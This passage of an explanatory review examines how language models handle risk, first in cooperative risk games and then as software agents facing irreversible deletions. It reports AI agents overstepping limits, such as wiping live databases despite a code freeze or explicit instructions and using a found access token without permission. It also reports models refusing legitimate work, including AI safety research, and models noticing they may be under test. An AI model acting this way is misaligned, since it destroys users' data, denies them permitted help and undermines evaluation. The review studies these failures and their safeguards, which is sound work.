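With the usual prompt, every model except Grok paid about a fair share at all positive levels of risk. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk, although this could not help anyone. No attitude to risk explains that, so these models seem to have paid their share out of habit. Neutral wording alone hardly changed this behavior. Stating a goal did change it, as in the slot-machine games, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then went from paying little at 10% risk to paying a full share at 90%.

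Flat payments, which stay the same at every positive risk, are harder to interpret. A Kelly player with no other money would pay 20 units to avoid losing everything whether the risk was 1% or 99%, but would pay nothing at zero risk. GPT-5.6 Luna followed this pattern under the usual prompt, as Claude and Gemini did once they were told that only their own payoff mattered. Their payments could therefore be flat because they gave ruin enormous weight. Huynh and colleagues likewise warn that strong risk aversion could explain the flat payments.

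When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified correctly whether paying or not paying would bring the higher average payoff, and they changed their answer as the risk rose. Misunderstanding the odds therefore does not fully explain why they still paid about the same amounts in the game. This could be another gap between knowledge and action, or a deliberate choice to accept a lower average payoff to avoid risk.

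The researchers also had each model play with five scripted partners. Four of the models adjusted their payments much more to the partners' behavior than to the risk. But when the partners never paid, Qwen and Grok each paid more than 11 units on average after the target had become impossible to reach. The prompt listed past payments but not the total in the pool, so bad arithmetic could explain some of this waste.

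Qwen also caused disasters that it could have prevented by paying 2 more units. With five partners who always paid their fair share, it paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so the group almost always missed the target by 2 units. Qwen had 22 units before the last round. Paying would have left it with 20 for certain, while not paying left it with an average of 22 × (1 − p), where p is the risk of losing everything. That average is less than 20 whenever p is above about 9%. At a risk of 90%, Qwen gave up nearly 18 units on average to save 2. But this may not reflect how much weight it gave to ruin. In games with its own copies, Qwen skipped the last payment about equally often whether or not the group needed it, so the round number alone may have triggered the decision.

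People respond more to the odds. In the original experiment, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008, human groups reached the target in half of the games when the risk of disaster was 90% and in none when it was 10%, according to Huynh and colleagues. Grok's groups reached the target in every game, but Grok paid so much that it kept 5 of its 40 units on average, barely more than the 4 it could expect at 90% risk if nobody paid anything.

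## Software agents and irreversible actions

The catastrophes in those games were fictional, but language models also run commands on real computers as software agents. For these agents, the closest thing to ruin is deleting data that nobody can restore. A delete command can be harmless if the data is backed up, but the agent may not know whether it is.

### Recognizing a risk and avoiding it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, examined whether agents avoid actions that they know are dangerous. They gave agents 144 tasks involving software tools, which another language model simulated so that no real data was at stake. From 934 runs, they kept 328 distinct ones in which an agent had done something risky, such as freeing up disk space by deleting files without checking whether they mattered. They turned each run into three tests:

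1. **Knowledge:** The model reads a short, abstract description of the situation and the action, and answers whether the action is risky.
2. **Identification:** The model reads the detailed record of the run and answers the same question.
3. **Execution:** The model takes over the task just before the risky action. Another model rates the safety of what it does next from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as a pass.

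The last two columns show execution results after the researchers added safety instructions or a checking step.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | With safety instructions | With a checking step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
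| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

Across the nine models in the study, the average pass rates were 99% for knowledge, 78% for identification and 13% for execution. (The drop from knowledge to identification is more than 23% in the abstract but 21 percentage points in the detailed results.) The gap between identification and execution was no smaller in more capable models.

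Every case came from a run in which an agent had already gone wrong, so the 13% doesn't estimate how often agents act safely in ordinary work. The high knowledge scores also don't show whether models can distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones, because every case was risky and a model that called everything dangerous would score 100%.

The checking step is more informative about the cause. A second copy of the same model reviewed each proposed action, using an abstract summary of the situation, and sent risky actions back with criticism. In the eight models that Tang and colleagues tested this way, the average pass rate rose from 14% to 69%, which the paper reports as a 55.3% improvement. Unsafe results therefore fell by about two-thirds.

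The checker was the same model as the agent, so it had no extra knowledge of danger. The agents had often failed to use knowledge they had, like the football-betting agents that wrote code for Kelly staking but never ran it. They may not have considered the risk while working, or they may have considered it but given more weight to finishing. The original prompt asked them only to complete the task, so some may have treated that as their sole goal. Tang and colleagues suspect that developers do most safety training on conversations, which may not prepare models to act, but they did not test this.

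Anthropic reported in 2026 that the newer model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive, so failing to notice the problem does not fully explain them. However, knowing that an action breaks a rule does not imply knowing that it is irreversible.

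### How agents have destroyed real data

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent made by Replit, a software development platform, when the agent deleted a live company database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. A "code and action freeze" was supposed to prevent any changes to the system at the time. When questioned, the agent replied that it had acted without authorization.

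In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Gizmochina, the agent was working in a test environment when it found that its account credentials did not match. It searched the code, found an access token in a separate file, and used the token to delete a storage volume at the cloud provider, Railway. The volume held the company's live database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the database and its backups were gone in nine seconds.

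The agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless asked, as Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. When the company's founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed which environment the command would affect instead of checking, and had guessed wrong, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*.

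The outage lasted 30 hours, or 1,800 minutes, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Suppose asking Crane first would have taken one minute and prevented the mistake. Counting only the outage, asking was worthwhile if the chance of deleting the wrong data was above 1 in 1,800. Even if the agent had expected an intact backup and only an hour's outage, the threshold would have been 1 in 60. An agent that was guessing had good reason to ask, but its failure to ask could reflect false confidence as easily as indifference to the loss.

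Other deletions were mistakes in carrying out a task. In July 2026, several people lost files while using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.6. On many computers, $HOME stands for the user's personal folder. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, explained that the model would try to point $HOME to a temporary folder and then delete the real personal folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). This usually happened when users had given the agent full access and turned off the sandbox, which limits the files an agent can change.

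*Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database describes a case in which the investor Matt Shumer stopped such a command only after it had deleted most of the files in his home folder. If Sottiaux's explanation is right, the model made an error in carrying out a safe plan and did not choose to risk the files, much like the delivery robot that plans a safe route but steers into the crowd.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an internal incident in which a user authorized a model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might be lost. OpenAI attributes such behavior to overeagerness and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed.

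A plan that is safe when completed can also be dangerous if interrupted. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes an agent that sometimes deleted and re-created a file when an edit failed. An interruption between those two steps can leave the user with no file. Writing the new copy before deleting the old one would remove that danger.

### What incident reports leave out

These cases show that agents can destroy valuable data, sometimes against instructions, but not how often they do. OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 deletions as extremely rare, according to The Decoder. Five deletions would be a rate of one in 2,000 over 10,000 sessions, but one in 20 million over 100 million sessions. People also hear about an agent's risky decision mainly when it goes wrong. If an agent deletes an unfamiliar folder that nobody needed, no one reports it, although the decision may have been just as careless.

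The causes are uncertain too, since an agent's own explanation may not be the real one. The PocketOS agent may not have known that deleting the volume would also delete the backups. It can also be unclear at first whether the loss is permanent. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion.

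Vaughan (2026) points out in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that none of the reported GPT-5.6 deletions happened behind Codex's sandbox or approval checks. That is a good reason to use these safeguards, but it does not mean that they make the model more careful. They may only stop the same mistakes from doing damage, as the human supervisor did in the Pong experiment.

Replaying a fixed set of tasks makes it possible to calculate how often a model misbehaves, because the total number of tasks is known. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which two models each continued 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff, using simulated tools. An automated monitor looked for behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, 73 times and GPT-6 Astra 34 times.

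These are rates of about 1 in 740 and 1 in 1,600. If the risk were the same and independent on every task, a company that ran 1,000 tasks would have a 74% chance of at least one flag with Sol and a 47% chance with Astra. The risk of losing data is lower, because the flags cover other faults, such as uploading sensitive data, as well as unapproved deletions. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. A difference in flag rates remained after leaving out tasks where either model showed such awareness.

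### Training agents to protect data

OpenAI has trained its coding models to avoid destroying users' work. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that earlier models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's changes. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits while GPT-5.3-Codex worked, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

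OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares scores on this problem with scores on a related one, in which an agent has to undo its own changes after a long task without undoing the user's. Higher scores are better, and 1 is the maximum.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Undoes its own changes perfectly | Preserves the user's work while undoing its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
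| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex improved on the first test and got worse on the other two, so learning to leave a user's edits alone did not teach it to protect them during a cleanup. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 directly on the cleanup problem, and it scored much higher there than GPT-5.3-Codex. These comparisons can't isolate the training's effect, because the models differ in other ways and OpenAI was also using extra cautious instructions in its tests at the time.

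For GPT-5.6, OpenAI dropped those instructions and relied on training to make the model more autonomous. Sol destroyed data slightly more often than GPT-5.5, scoring 0.83 for avoiding overwrites compared with 0.88. An agent can get a perfect score on that measure by doing nothing, so OpenAI also counts how often a model completes the task correctly without overwriting anything. Both models scored 0.44 on this second measure.

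The tests for GPT-6 Astra used simulated workplaces and deliberately ambiguous instructions. Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none. When the prompt included a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, neither took a destructive action. As in the study by Tang and colleagues, an instruction alone changed much of the behavior.

An agent that scores zero on these tests could still cause rare disasters, just as the simulated humanoid still fell occasionally. The tests also don't measure how much weight an agent gives to whether an action can be undone. To measure that, researchers could give an agent the same deletion task with and without a backup, tell it whether there is a backup, and see whether it checks more carefully without one.

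### The cost of stopping to ask

An agent that asks before every deletion would also weigh the risk badly. If a question takes one minute to answer and each deletion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a 30-hour outage, people would spend about 1,700 hours answering questions for every outage they prevented. OpenAI treats needless requests for confirmation as a fault and tests whether agents ask permission when the task is already clear.

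In Tang and colleagues' experiment, either the safety instructions or the checking step raised average helpfulness from 0.7 to 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 3. But all the tasks came from runs that had gone wrong, where caution is most useful. Measuring how often a checker interrupts harmless work would require testing it on harmless tasks.

There is clearer evidence that models can be too cautious about misuse. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos Preview refused 18% of simulated requests for help with AI safety research, compared with 12% for Claude Opus 4.6, though most of these refusals were partial. Such refusals waste users' time without protecting any data, and news outlets are much less likely to report them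 than a deleted database.
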